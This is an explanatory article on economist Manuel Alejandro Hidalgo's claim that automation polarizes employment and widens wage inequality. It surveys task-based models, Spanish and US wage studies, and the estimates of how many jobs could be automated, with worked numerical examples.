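# Manuel Alejandro Hidalgo on technological change, wage polarization and inequality

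## Hidalgo's argument and the theory of tasks behind it

Manuel Alejandro Hidalgo Pérez is an economist in Seville who studies how technology changes wages and employment and writes about the subject for the general public. They have taught at Universidad Pablo de Olavide since 1998 and completed a doctorate at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona in 2008, according to the Olavide staff profile *Manuel Alejandro Hidalgo Pérez*. RePEc's index of economics papers, *Manuel Alejandro Hidalgo*, lists their work from 2008 to 2019, much of it on Spanish wages, education and information technology. Hidalgo has also written columns for the newspapers Cinco Días and El País, and the 2018 book *El empleo del futuro* ("The Employment of the Future"), according to the profile *Manuel Hidalgo Pérez* from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank where they are a fellow.

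Hidalgo argues that machines take over routine tasks, meaning tasks that follow explicit rules. Many of those tasks belong to jobs with middling skill and pay, particularly in industry, so such jobs become fewer. Employment then shifts toward low-paid and high-paid jobs, and wage inequality grows. Hidalgo Pérez (2024), in *The Risks of the AI Revolution*, summarizes the argument and concludes: "Inequality will be the main factor to watch, not technological unemployment." On this view, new technology destroys some jobs, but higher productivity creates others, and the effect is mainly on how earnings are distributed.

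Other economists developed the theory behind Hidalgo's argument, starting in the early 2000s. It solidly supports the claim that middle-skill employment shrinks. The claim that inequality rises needs further support, because in the standard version the gap between low and middle wages narrows.

### From skill bias to tasks

From about 1980 the pay of American college graduates pulled away from everyone else's, even though the number of graduates was growing. The usual explanation was skill-biased technical change: new technology, computers above all, raises demand for educated workers relative to less educated ones. The textbook model has two groups of workers, H with more education and L with less, and it gives the skill premium (how much more the educated earn) as

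ln(w_H / w_L) = ((σ − 1)/σ) · ln(A_H / A_L) − (1/σ) · ln(H / L)

Here w is the wage, A is the productivity that technology gives each group, and σ measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other. If σ is above 1, technology that favours the educated raises the premium, while a larger supply of graduates lowers it.

This works well for a single gap between two groups, but with only two groups it can't describe a shrinking middle. Adding a third group is not enough, because if technology simply favours skill, each step up in education should bring a better outcome, with the least educated doing worst. Economists instead found that in the United States and much of Europe, the share of employment in low-paid jobs held steady or grew, the share in high-paid jobs grew, and the share in between shrank. This pattern is called employment polarization. Its counterpart in pay is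 wage polarization, in which both high and low wages rise relative to middle wages.

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, made the more basic objection that "skill-biased" only labels the correlation between computers and educated labour, and does not explain what computers do that makes educated workers more useful. To explain this, they looked at tasks. A task is a unit of work that produces output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, whether it is manual (moving a windshield into place on an assembly line) or cognitive (bookkeeping). A task is nonroutine if nobody can write down its rules well enough, because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed, people know more than they can tell. The paper's examples were driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled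 cheque. Machines now do both, having learned from examples instead of written rules, so the boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks has moved.

Their formal model is short:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

In the model, output Q depends on routine labour L_R, computer capital C and nonroutine labour L_N. Routine labour and computers are added together, so an employer can replace one with the other, and the price of computing caps the wage for a unit of routine work. Nonroutine labour multiplies that sum, so it becomes more valuable as routine input gets cheaper and more plentiful. The price of computers is the only driver of change in the model. As it falls, workers with a small advantage in routine work switch to nonroutine work.

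To test this, Autor and colleagues matched official descriptions of what American jobs involve to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, mostly in industries that were computerizing fast. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the same industries showed only small and statistically insignificant shifts. This is probably the paper's most persuasive result, since a long-running trend with another cause should have appeared earlier. The shift also occurred among workers at every level of education, so it is hard to attribute to more schooling. The model could account for 60% of the estimated shift in demand toward college labour between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that contribution came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

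The formal model leaves out nonroutine manual work such as cleaning, on the grounds that computers neither replaced it nor helped it much. The model therefore explains why educated workers gained, but it explains little about the bottom of the labour market.

### Three groups and two thresholds

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor filled that gap in 2011 with a model that has become the standard reference. It places tasks on a line from 0 to 1, from the simplest to the most complex, and divides workers into three groups with low, medium and high skill. Anyone can do any task, but the groups differ in how much they produce. The model relies on comparative advantage: as tasks become more complex, the productivity of high-skill workers rises relative to that of medium-skill workers, and that of medium-skill workers rises relative to that of low-skill workers.

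Employers give each task to whoever can do it most cheaply per unit of output, and comparative advantage then cuts the line in two places. Low-skill workers do everything from 0 up to a threshold I_L, medium-skill workers do the tasks between I_L and a higher threshold I_H, and high-skill workers do the rest. At each threshold the two neighbouring groups cost exactly the same per unit. At I_L, for instance,

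w_L / a_L(I_L) = w_M / a_M(I_L)

where a is output per worker in that task. Neither threshold is fixed. If medium-skill workers become cheaper, employers give them some tasks that used to belong to their neighbours, and their stretch of the line widens on both sides. The two-group model has nothing like this, since it treats a worker's skill and a worker's job as the same thing.

In the simplest version of the model, buyers spend an equal amount on every task. Each group's total pay is then proportional to the length of its stretch, and relative wages follow directly. With M and H as the numbers of medium- and high-skill workers,

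w_H / w_M = [(1 − I_H) / (I_H − I_L)] · (M / H)

Capital is a fourth candidate for each task. A machine takes a task when its cost per unit of output is below that of the cheapest worker. Suppose a clerk costs €18 an hour and handles 12 invoices in that time, which works out to €1.50 per invoice. Software that does the job for €1.20 will replace the clerk, whether or not it is better than the clerk in any wider sense.

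When machines take over a block of tasks in the middle of the range, medium-skill workers have fewer tasks to share among the same number of people, so their wage falls relative to both other groups. Because they now cost less to employ, they take on some simpler tasks and some more complex ones. The high-to-medium wage gap widens and the medium-to-low gap narrows, which is wage polarization. The gap between high-skill and low-skill wages can widen or narrow. It widens if the displaced workers are better suited to low-skill tasks than to high-skill ones, because they then compete mostly with low-skill workers.

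### A worked example

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, machines take over half of the routine jobs. Of the 20 people who lose their jobs, 12 move down to manual work and 8 move up to abstract work such as design or management.

| | Manual | Routine | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Workers after | 42 | 20 | 38 |
| Monthly pay before | €1,000 | €1,500 | €2,500 |

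Employment has polarized, since the middle share has halved and both ends have grown. The effect on pay at the bottom is less clear. Manual workers earned €30,000 between them at the start. If customers still spend that much on manual work, the 42 people who now do it each get about €714. Spending has to rise by 40% to keep pay at €1,000. It might, since automation makes other goods cheaper and better-paid people buy more restaurant meals and childcare. If it rises by less, automation lowers the pay of people who were already doing manual work, even though machines took over none of their tasks.

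Inequality can also rise without any change in what each job pays. If the three pay levels in the table stay fixed while the share of middle-paid jobs shrinks, average pay barely moves, from €1,650 to €1,670, but the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out pay is) rises from about €594 to €675. Economists call this a composition effect, a change in the wage distribution caused by changes in who does which job. It is one way a shrinking middle can lead to the rising inequality in Hidalgo's argument, even where low wages are catching up with middle ones.

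The example has no unemployment only because it assumes that all 20 people find new work. The task models similarly assume that wages adjust until everyone has a job, so they can't be evidence that technological unemployment is a minor worry. Hidalgo has to support that claim with history instead, and the 2024 article does so by noting that technology has not eliminated jobs on a massive scale in the past.

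### Why machines start in the middle

Acemoglu and Autor assumed that machines take the middle tasks. Autor's explanation, which draws on Polanyi, is that much low-paid work needs dexterity and tacit knowledge that programmers can't write down. In *Automation and Polarization*, Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) add that low-paid work is often too cheap to be worth automating.

Their model replaces the three groups with a continuous range of skills. The simplest task stays with the least skilled workers if

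w₀ / ψ₀ < (1/q) / ψ_k

The left side is the wage of the least skilled worker divided by that worker's output in the task, and the right side is the cost of a unit of capital divided by its output in the same task. The condition can hold because machines are bad at the task, which is Autor's point, or because the wage is low. If a cleaner costs €10 an hour and cleans four rooms in that time, each room costs €2.50. Employers would then not buy a robot that cleans a room for €3, even if it worked well.

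When machines start in the middle, a further fall in the price of capital spreads automation in both directions, and employment and wages both polarize. Across the whole range of skills, the closer a worker is to the automated tasks, the worse that worker's wage does relative to others. The average wage always rises in the model, although this depends on assumptions such as a constant cost of capital. Workers whose strengths closely match the machine's take a real pay cut. Absolute losses are most likely early on, when machines do few tasks and the overall productivity gain is small.

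Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted the model to American wages, using earlier estimates of automation's effects between 1980 and 2016. In those estimates, automation widened the gap between the 90th percentile of wages and the median by 0.16 log points, or about 17%. The gap between the median and the 10th percentile hardly changed. Automation hurt wages most around the 30th percentile, so the lower middle of the distribution lost more than the exact middle. For the United States, at least, this supports Hidalgo's link between automation and inequality, but nearly all of the extra inequality is in the upper half of the distribution.

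In the model, a binding minimum wage can move automation from the middle to the bottom, provided the low-skill workers who keep their jobs have no particular advantage over machines in the simplest tasks. If the cleaner's pay rises to €13, for example, a room costs €3.25 and the robot becomes cheaper. Acemoglu and Loebbing simulated a rise in the American minimum wage from $10.35, the average across states in 2022, to about $16. In the simulation, wages rose by up to 10% at the bottom and fell by up to 5% at the top, while employment dropped by about 10%, with all the losses among the lowest paid.

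The model may overstate that job loss because it assumes perfectly competitive labour markets, where a binding minimum wage necessarily prices some workers out. Where employers have the power to hold pay below what workers produce, a higher minimum may eliminate fewer jobs, or none. There is better evidence that more expensive labour leads to more automation. Acemoglu and Loebbing cite patent evidence that higher low-skill wages encourage automation inventions. They also cite a study finding that after the United States ended the Bracero programme and shut out about half a million Mexican farmworkers, farms replaced much of the missing labour with machines.

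Polarization may also be only a phase. If capital becomes cheap enough, and machines have their greatest advantage over people in simple tasks, automation eventually takes over all tasks below some level of complexity. Further automation then pushes all workers toward more complex tasks and widens wage gaps across the whole wage scale, with the lowest paid doing worst. The rise in inequality that Hidalgo warns about would therefore be clearest after employment had stopped polarizing.

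Acemoglu and Loebbing also simulated artificial intelligence, which they treated as capital getting better at tasks that machines had not yet taken over. They compared it with a general fall in the cost of capital that raised net output by the same amount. Both polarized employment and wages, but the lowest paid did worse and the highest paid did better with AI. That result depends heavily on how they represented AI, and they acknowledge considerable uncertainty about which tasks it will affect.

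## What Hidalgo's wage studies found in Spain and the United States, 2008 to 2022

Hidalgo's academic papers on wages mostly describe falling inequality. In Spain, the pay advantage of male graduates shrank from the early 1990s until at least 2008. In the United States, the wages of low earners moved closer together during the 1990s, while routine jobs were disappearing. These findings don't refute Hidalgo's public argument, but they make it harder to infer rising inequality from a decline in middle-wage jobs.

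### Supply and demand for graduates in Spain

The number of young Spanish graduates grew extraordinarily fast. Between 1977 and 2009 it multiplied by 4.5 among men aged 25 to 29 and by 6 among women of that age, as Felgueroso, Hidalgo and Jiménez-Martín (2010) report in *Explaining the fall of the skill wage premium in Spain*. The two-group formula for the skill premium gives a simple way to work out what such an expansion does to pay. In terms of growth rates, it becomes

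Δ ln(w_H / w_L) = (ΔD − ΔS) / σ

The left side is the growth of the skill premium. ΔS is the growth in the number of educated workers relative to less educated ones, and ΔD is the growth in employers' relative demand for them. When employers can easily substitute one group for the other (a high σ), an imbalance between supply and demand changes pay only a little.

Suppose demand for graduates grows by 4% a year, supply grows by 7%, and σ is 2. The premium then falls by 1.5% a year. If supply growth slows to 6%, the premium falls by 1% a year. The premium falls in both cases even though employers want more graduates every year, perhaps because of new technology.

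Hidalgo found something close to this for Spain in a 2008 working paper, which the journal Revista de Economía Aplicada published in 2010 as *A Demand-Supply Analysis of the Spanish Education Wage Premium*. Demand for education grew at a steady rate through the 1980s and 1990s, but the growth of supply varied, which explains why the premium fell faster in the first decade than in the second. Felgueroso and colleagues cite declines of 1.52% in the 1980s and 0.92% in the 1990s without saying whether these are annual rates. They probably are, since a total fall of 1.5% over ten years would be too small to need much explanation. Annual declines of this size would cut the ratio of educated to less educated pay by about 14% over the 1980s and 9% over the 1990s.

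The equation has no separate term for technology. "Demand" covers everything that makes employers want educated workers, including computers, trade and the growth of public services. Steady demand growth is therefore compatible with skill-biased technical change but doesn't measure it.

There is also some doubt about whether returns to education fell in the 1980s. Hidalgo's 2010 study and an earlier one by Alberto Abadie, both based on household budget surveys, found that they did. Social security records, which Hidalgo later analysed with Florentino Felgueroso and Sergi Jiménez-Martín, suggest that the premium rose during the 1980s and fell only from the early 1990s. The three economists urge a lot of caution about the early records, because these leave out people who had died or dropped out of the system by the 2000s. Their literature review found no consensus on the 1980s, but all the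 evidence pointed to a fall from the mid-1990s.

### How far the premium fell

Overall wage inequality among Spanish men was also falling. The 90-10 ratio, a common measure, divides the earnings of someone at the 90th percentile by those of someone at the 10th. Among men working full time, it fell from 4.2 in 1995 to 3.6 in 2002 and 3.3 in 2006, according to figures Felgueroso and colleagues took from Spain's wage structure survey. In their comparison, the ratio fell much less in France and rose in Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

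The table gives the graduate premium, meaning how much more university graduates aged 25 to 54 earned on average than workers with only compulsory schooling.

| | 1995 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, monthly pay, social security records | 88% | 69% |
| Men, hourly pay, wage structure survey | 113% | 94% |
| Women, monthly pay, social security records | 77% | 75% |
| Women, hourly pay, wage structure survey | 80% | 64% |

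For men, both sources show the premium falling by about 19 percentage points. For women, it appears stable when measured by monthly pay but much lower when measured by hourly pay, possibly because the mix of part-time and full-time work changed. The social security records don't identify part-time work reliably, so Felgueroso and colleagues left women out of the rest of their analysis. Their explanations for the falling premium therefore apply to men, mainly those aged 30 to 44 between 1988 and 2008.

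The records track people from job to job, which is a great advantage. Their main drawback is that recorded pay stops at the ceiling for social security contributions, so the researchers had to estimate the earnings of anyone above it. Graduates often hit the ceiling, and their measured wage premium therefore depends partly on those estimates.

### Graduates in jobs below their training

Many Spanish graduates took jobs that did not require a degree, a situation economists call occupational mismatch. In the 2000s Spaniards coined the word *mileuristas* for people over 30 who still earned no more than €1,000 a month, many of them better educated than their bosses.

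Mismatch can lower the average premium through a composition effect. If 70 out of 100 graduates have graduate-level jobs and earn 80% more than less educated workers, while the other 30 earn 20% more, the average premium is 62%. If 20 graduates then move from the better-paid jobs to the worse-paid ones, the premium drops to 50%, although neither kind of job pays less than before.

In Spain, Felgueroso and colleagues estimated that, after controlling for experience, graduates aged 30 to 44 in jobs that matched their education earned about 73% more than less educated men in 1982 and about 93% more at the end of the period. Mismatched graduates earned about 11% more in 1982 and 8% more in 2005. But the average premium for all graduates was practically the same at the end as in 1982, because a growing share of them were mismatched.

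Composition can't explain the whole decline, however. The premium for graduates in matching jobs fell from a peak of about 123% in 1999 to that final 93%, and the premium for mismatched graduates fell too. In a later version of the study, *The puzzling fall in the wage skill premium in Spain*, Hidalgo, Jimenez-Martin and Felgueroso (2014) therefore conclude that mismatch accounts for only part of the decline. The journal The Manchester School published the study two years later as Felgueroso, Hidalgo and Jimenez-Martin (2016), *The Puzzling Fall of the Wage Skill Premium in Spain*.

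### Experience, tenure and temporary contracts

The other part of the explanation concerns what employers pay for experience. Felgueroso and colleagues distinguished general experience, experience in the same industry, and tenure, meaning time with the same firm. These are hard to separate because each year in the same job adds a year to all three.

New hires have no tenure, so their wages help separate the value of general experience from that of tenure. In a hypothetical example that ignores industry experience, a beginner earns €1,200 a month, a new hire with ten years' experience earns €1,500, and a colleague who spent the same ten years at the firm earns €1,700. General experience is then worth €300 a month and tenure €200.

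The comparison is misleading if people change firms only when they get an unusually good offer. Felgueroso and colleagues therefore followed a method by Christian Dustmann and Costas Meghir and repeated the analysis on men who had lost their jobs in firm closures or mass layoffs, and so had not chosen to move. They also corrected for the possibility that abler workers accumulate more experience and that some displaced workers never take another job.

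With experience and tenure accounted for, the graduate wage premium fell from about 0.30 log points (roughly 35%) in 1988–1996 to 0.185 (roughly 20%) in 1997–2008. After 1997, an additional year in the labour market also raised graduates' pay by less than before and less educated workers' pay by more.

Felgueroso and colleagues also blame temporary contracts, which kept well-matched graduates from building up experience and tenure. This explanation is the weaker part of the paper. Average tenure fell by more than three years between 1988 and 2008, but the drop was 3.7 years among the less educated and only 2.0 among graduates. On its own, that difference should have widened the pay gap. In the paper's own breakdown of the premium, the decline also comes from lower returns to experience and tenure, while changes in the amounts of each hardly mattered.

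Temporary contracts could still have lowered graduates' returns to experience if people learn less in a succession of short jobs, making each year of experience worth less to the next employer. But less educated workers had temporary contracts too, and their returns to general experience rose. The paper doesn't really explain why moving between short jobs would have hurt graduates more.

The paper offers several other possible explanations. The economic boom after 1997 may have created mostly low-skilled jobs. Unions and employers set many Spanish wages through collective bargaining, which Felgueroso and colleagues suspect increasingly favoured less educated workers with secure jobs, though they say this needs more research.

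Technology seems to have widened the pay gap between graduates and everyone else, while other forces narrowed it by more. Felgueroso and colleagues compared regions by the share of information and communication technology in their capital stock. In 1988–1996, a higher share was associated with higher pay for less educated men. In 1997–2008, when most of this technology arrived, it was associated with clearly lower pay for them, and there was no significant effect on graduates. The regional comparison can't prove that the technology caused the lower pay.

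### Routine workers in the United States

Hidalgo's research on the United States, with the economist Benedetto Molinari, covers the 1990s, when automation was eliminating routine jobs and inequality among low earners fell. In the working paper *Learning New Technology*, Hidalgo and Molinari (2015) tested and found little support for the explanation the task model would give, that machines lowered the pay of routine tasks.

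They considered another possibility, which is that wages became more alike among routine workers themselves. Economists call wage differences between workers in the same category within-group inequality. To measure how much each change mattered, Hidalgo and Molinari used counterfactual quantile regression, which works roughly as follows:

1. An ordinary regression estimates the average wage of workers with given characteristics, such as their schooling and the tasks they do. A quantile regression also estimates other points in the distribution, for example the 10th and 90th percentiles among routine workers with the same schooling. This captures how widely wages vary inside a group.
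2. Researchers estimate these pay patterns separately for an early year and a late year.
3. They apply the early year's pay patterns to the late year's workers. The result is a hypothetical wage distribution in which the workforce has changed and the pay patterns have not.
4. The difference between the early year's actual wages and the hypothetical ones is the effect of changes in the workforce. The difference between the hypothetical wages and the late year's actual ones is the effect of changes in pay patterns. Researchers can divide this second effect further by changing one part of the pay pattern at a time, such as the average gap between routine and other workers.

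The same logic works for other causes. *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions* (2009), a paper on the statistical theory, applies it to American wages between 1979 and 1988 to separate the effects of the minimum wage, falling union membership, other changes in the workforce, and pay patterns. In all these applications, the method is a form of accounting that holds pay patterns fixed while the workforce changes, but in a real economy a large movement of workers would also alter pay.

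Hidalgo and Molinari attribute the whole decline in inequality among low earners in the 1990s to wages becoming more similar among routine workers. They find that changes in the pay gap between routine work and work that computers did not affect played a negligible role. *The effect of early automation on the wage distribution*, the journal version (Hidalgo-Pérez and Molinari, 2022), keeps the main conclusion that lower pay for routine tasks was not the reason low earners' wages converged.

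Hidalgo and Molinari explain why routine workers' wages became more alike with a model in which workers differ in skill, choose their occupation, and must bear a learning cost to use new technology. If that cost were equivalent to €200 a month, for example, someone who could earn €300 more with the technology would switch, but someone who could earn only €100 more would not. As technology improves in the model, these choices change who does routine work. The range of skills among routine workers shrinks, so their wages converge.

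The wage gap among routine workers can narrow simply because some of them leave, even if nobody who stays gets a raise or a pay cut. In an invented example, five routine workers earn €1,100, €1,300, €1,500, €1,700 and €1,900 a month, so the best paid earns 1.73 times as much as the worst paid. If both the best and worst paid leave, that ratio drops to 1.31 and the average stays at €1,500. If only the best paid leaves, the ratio drops to 1.55 and the average falls to €1,400. If only the worst paid leaves, the ratio drops to 1.46 and the average rises to €1,600.

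The effect on inequality among all low earners depends on where workers who leave routine jobs go. If one of the lowest-paid routine workers moves to a cleaning job that pays even less, inequality falls among routine workers but may rise across the lower half of the labour market. In the model, technical change can raise inequality in one part of the distribution and lower it in another, even with fixed pay gaps between occupations, because it changes the average skill of each group.

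The data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Wage surveys record schooling and age, but they miss much of what makes one clerk more productive than another. If a group's unrecorded skills become more similar, a quantile regression shows only that its wages have converged. It would show the same thing if everyone had stayed and the technology had made skill matter less. Economists have proposed this second explanation too. For example, a clerk who spells perfectly loses an advantage once everyone has a spellchecker. Rising minimum wages and the low unemployment of the late 1990s could also explain the convergence. Inequality among low earners rose again after 2000, which may be why Hidalgo and Molinari's later title refers to "early" automation.

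More recent work supports their focus on differences within occupations. In *Labor Market Polarization and Inequality*, Erosa, Fuster and colleagues (2025) modelled how Americans have chosen occupations since 1980. They found that shifts in demand between occupations had large effects on employment and average wages, but explained essentially none of the steep rise in wage inequality. Most of that rise came from growing differences in productivity among people in the same occupation. Acemoglu and Loebbing, by contrast, estimated that automation substantially widened the gap between high and middle wages. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies classify causes, since technology could itself have made workers in the same occupation more unequal.

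In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Hunt and Nunn (2019) raise the related concern that studies of polarization usually rank whole occupations by pay, which hides the variation within each occupation. They instead sorted individual workers into fixed bands of real hourly wages. The share earning middle wages had still declined since 1973, so the shrinking middle is not just a product of averaging.

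### What this means for the link between automation and inequality

Automation can polarize employment without raising every measure of inequality. Hidalgo and Molinari describe a narrowing wage gap among low earners, while Acemoglu and Loebbing describe a widening one among higher earners. Both can happen at once, and a single index such as the 90-10 ratio would then combine the two changes. Hidalgo's warning about inequality is most convincing for the top half of earners.

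The Spanish results also show that technology is only one influence on wages, and not always the strongest. In the earlier example, demand grew by 4% a year, but the premium fell because supply grew by 7%. Had supply grown by only 2%, the same demand growth would have raised the premium by 1% a year. A fall in inequality therefore doesn't show that automation is harmless. *New technologies and the rise of wage inequality* (2026) identifies automation as a key driver of inequality in Spain between 2000 and 2019, a period that includes several years of wage compression.

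*Returns to Skills and the Distribution of Wages*, a study of Spain from 1995 to 2010, also finds that wage inequality fell until 2006, largely because the return to education declined. Inequality then rose, and by 2010 it was roughly back at its 1995 level. Hidalgo's social security data end in 2008, too early to capture much of that rise.

The number of graduates aged 25 to 29 also began to fall after 2005, because the generations reaching that age were smaller. The relative supply of graduates could still rise as older, less educated workers retired, but Spain no longer had growing numbers of young graduates to hold down the wage premium.

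## The 2018 book, estimates of automatable jobs and Spain's labour market

Hidalgo wrote *El empleo del futuro* for general readers at a time when many people expected robots to take their jobs. Lahera Sanchez (2022) describes a revival of the late-1970s fear of mass technological unemployment, and quotes a headline in the newspaper El Correo warning that up to 38% of employment was in danger. Much of the alarm goes back to a 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. A later method put the figure at about 9%. For Spain, the two methods give 36% and 10%. None of these numbers is a forecast of unemployment. Spain probably lost middle-paid jobs before and after the 2008 crisis, but automation was not the only likely cause.

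### The book's argument and advice

Deusto, an imprint of Planeta, released the book on 6 September 2018. In it, Hidalgo asks whether technological unemployment is inevitable. According to the publisher's summary, Planeta's *El empleo del futuro* (2018), his answer is no, because although technology eliminates a great many occupations, history shows that it ends up creating more jobs than it destroys. Planeta calls Hidalgo's outlook optimistic and says the book advises workers on staying employable and firms on preparing for the change.

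In a review of the book for the journal Razón y Fe, José Manuel Iglesias Granda (2020) presents Hidalgo as more worried. In this account, Hidalgo thinks the fear of mass unemployment has no historical basis, but insists that working conditions could get worse for many people, especially those who fail to keep up with digitalization. Hidalgo also warns that digital platforms, outsourcing and market power could damage the welfare state and workers' existing rights, and wants governments to steer technological change and move quickly on laws that protect workers from large employers.

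Hidalgo was already writing about market power in June 2018. *Los gigantes de internet* (Hidalgo, 2018), an essay on the big internet companies, begins with the 1911 break-up of the oil monopoly Standard Oil.

Iglesias Granda finds the call for new laws rather hollow, because large companies control the digital transformation and have no interest in them. The objection has some force, but Spain did pass a law in 2021 that required delivery platforms to treat riders as employees. Glovo resisted for years and announced only in December 2024 that it would employ its riders.

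There is good evidence that technology creates more jobs than it destroys in the long run. In *Transformación digital y consecuencias para el empleo en España*, Gortazar (2018) writes that employment rates rose in all developed economies as new production methods spread in the 19th and 20th centuries, but adds that it is not clear this will happen again. BBVA's *El empleo del Futuro* (2017), a slide presentation with the same title as Hidalgo's book, cites research on 27 European countries which found that technology that replaced routine work raised total employment between 1999 and 2010.

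Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimates for the United States, reported by Franco Guiu (2023) in *Automatización y empleo*, are less reassuring. Between 1947 and 1987, machines taking over existing tasks reduced demand for labour by 0.48% a year, and new tasks for people raised it by the same amount. Between 1987 and 2017, the loss grew to 0.7% a year and the gain shrank to 0.35%. Over thirty years that gap adds up to about 10%, before counting the extra demand from higher productivity. Employment can still grow, but new tasks evidently do not always offset those lost to automation.

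### How 47% became 9%

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford produced the 47% figure in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, judging from job descriptions whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of the work. They then trained a statistical model on these labels, using nine job characteristics that make automation difficult, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.

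Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high risk if its probability of automation was above 70%. These occupations employed 47% of American workers, a figure that many repeated, including Telos, a magazine published by the Telefónica foundation. The figure is based on what machines might become technically able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. It does not account for new jobs or for whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker. Telos' *¿Por qué una máquina puede sustituir a un contable* points out that some headlines nevertheless suggested that robots were going to replace 47% of workers.

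The estimate also depends on those 70 judgments. If the experts were too confident about what machines could do, the model extended that error to the other 632 occupations.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people in the same occupation do different tasks. They used an OECD survey in which workers reported their tasks, and estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with those tasks. They then used these estimates to calculate a probability for each worker. On average across 21 OECD countries, only 9% of workers had a probability above 70%.

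The two methods classify bookkeeping clerks differently. Frey and Osborne gave them a 98% probability of automation, so every bookkeeping clerk counts as high risk. Arntz and colleagues pointed out that only 24% of them do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Suppose that, of 100 clerks, 20 enter figures alone all day and have an 80% probability of automation, while the other 80 also deal with clients and have a 60% probability. The occupation method would classify all 100 as high risk, while the task method would classify only 20 that way.

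The average probability among these 100 clerks is still 64%. If the threshold were 55% instead of 70%, the task method would also count all of them. Part of the drop from 47% to 9% therefore comes from workers who fall just below a rather arbitrary threshold, and the remaining 91% are not necessarily safe. Arntz and colleagues also started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so their study is not an independent check on the original 70 judgments. Their method is better for estimating how many whole jobs could disappear, because a clerk who spends the afternoon with clients is harder to replace than one who doesn't.

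The United States has not lost anything close to 47% of its jobs. It had about 20 million more jobs in 2023 than in 2013, and unemployment had fallen from about 7% to below 4%. This refutes the headlines more than the study, since Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs could technically be automated, and their two-decade horizon runs to 2033. Their list of obstacles to automation is now badly out of date, though. Language models write and argue well, which Frey and Osborne treated as difficult for machines in 2013.

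It is not clear what Hidalgo made of either number. Neither the publisher's summary nor the review of *El empleo del futuro* mentions them, and the 2024 article by Hidalgo Pérez cites neither study. Ferreiro-Seoane, Mogo-Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Polarización y riesgo de automatización del empleo en el mercado laboral español*, draw on a 2019 chapter in which Hidalgo explains that a machine replaces a worker if it can do all the tasks in a job, but complements the worker if it can do only some. The jobs open to displaced workers then depend on how well their skills fit the new technology, which is a reason for the book's emphasis on employability.

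### Estimates for Spain

Rafael Doménech and colleagues at BBVA Research, the bank's economics department, applied both methods to Spanish labour force data for 2011 to 2016. According to Franco Guiu, their 2018 study found that 36% of employment was at high risk by Frey and Osborne's method and 10% by that of Arntz and colleagues. Franco Guiu attributes the difference between the 36% for Spain and the 47% for the United States to the industries in which each country specializes. But the choice of method changes the Spanish figure by 26 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the two countries.

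Ferreiro-Seoane and colleagues class Frey and Osborne's study and the BBVA study as forecasts of a net loss of jobs. A net loss is hard to infer from the percentages alone, which cover only existing jobs. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom the BBVA slides cite, attributes much of the current pessimism to people's inability to imagine future occupations.

The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2023* put 28% of Spanish jobs in the occupations at highest risk of automation, close to the average of 27% for OECD countries. The estimate is based on experts' views of which skills and abilities machines can replace, including through AI. It classifies whole occupations, so Arntz and colleagues' objection applies to it too. Because the earlier estimate of 36% used a different definition of high risk, the lower figure doesn't mean that Spanish jobs have become safer.

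### Did the middle shrink?

Hidalgo's argument depends less on these forecasts than on whether middle-paid jobs have become scarcer. Gortazar describes conflicting findings for Spain before the 2008 crisis. Some studies found employment polarization, while others found upgrading, in which employment moves steadily from worse-paid jobs to better-paid ones. Nearly all found growth in the best-paid jobs, but economists disagreed about whether the losses were in the middle or at the bottom.

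In *Cambio tecnológico y polarización en España*, Sebastián Lago (2017) tried to explain why researchers using the same general approach reached opposite conclusions. These researchers define a job as an occupation within an industry, such as managers in agriculture, and rank all jobs by average pay. Then they measure how employment in each job changed between two years. To make the results easier to read, they often combine jobs into low, middle and high groups, whose sizes they choose themselves. One well-known series of European studies used groups containing 29%, 49% and 22% of employment.

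An invented example shows how much this can matter. Ten jobs, ranked from the worst paid to the best paid, each start with 10% of employment. Their shares then change as follows, in percentage points:

| Job | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | +2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

If only job 1 counts as low-paid and jobs 9 and 10 as high-paid, the low group gains 2 points, the middle loses 5 and the top gains 3, which is polarization. If jobs 1 to 3 count as low-paid, the low group loses 2 points, the middle loses 1 and the top still gains 3, so the same data look like upgrading.

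Researchers can avoid grouping by fitting a curve to all the jobs at once:

Δ ln E_j = β₀ + β₁ ln w_j + β₂ (ln w_j)²

Here E_j is employment in job j, and w_j is its average wage in the first year. If β₂ is positive and statistically significant, the curve bends upward, as it would if employment had grown faster at both ends of the wage range than in the middle. But an upward-bending curve can also rise all the way from the lowest wage to the highest, so its low point, at ln w = −β₁ / (2β₂), also has to be somewhere in the middle of the range.

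After dealing with these measurement problems, Sebastián Lago concluded that Spanish employment did polarize between 1994 and 2008. In a later study, *Cambio tecnológico, estructura ocupacional y desigualdad de género en España* (Sebastian, 2026), the same economist found clear polarization between 1994 and 2004, a sharper loss of middle-paid jobs between 2004 and 2014, and a shift toward upgrading since then.

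Employment changed very differently for men and women, which the averages do not show. Between 1994 and 2004, women's employment grew in every part of the wage scale, while men's grew only in the best-paid occupations. In the following decade, women's employment grew near the bottom of the scale and in the top fifth, and men made only slight gains at the two extremes.

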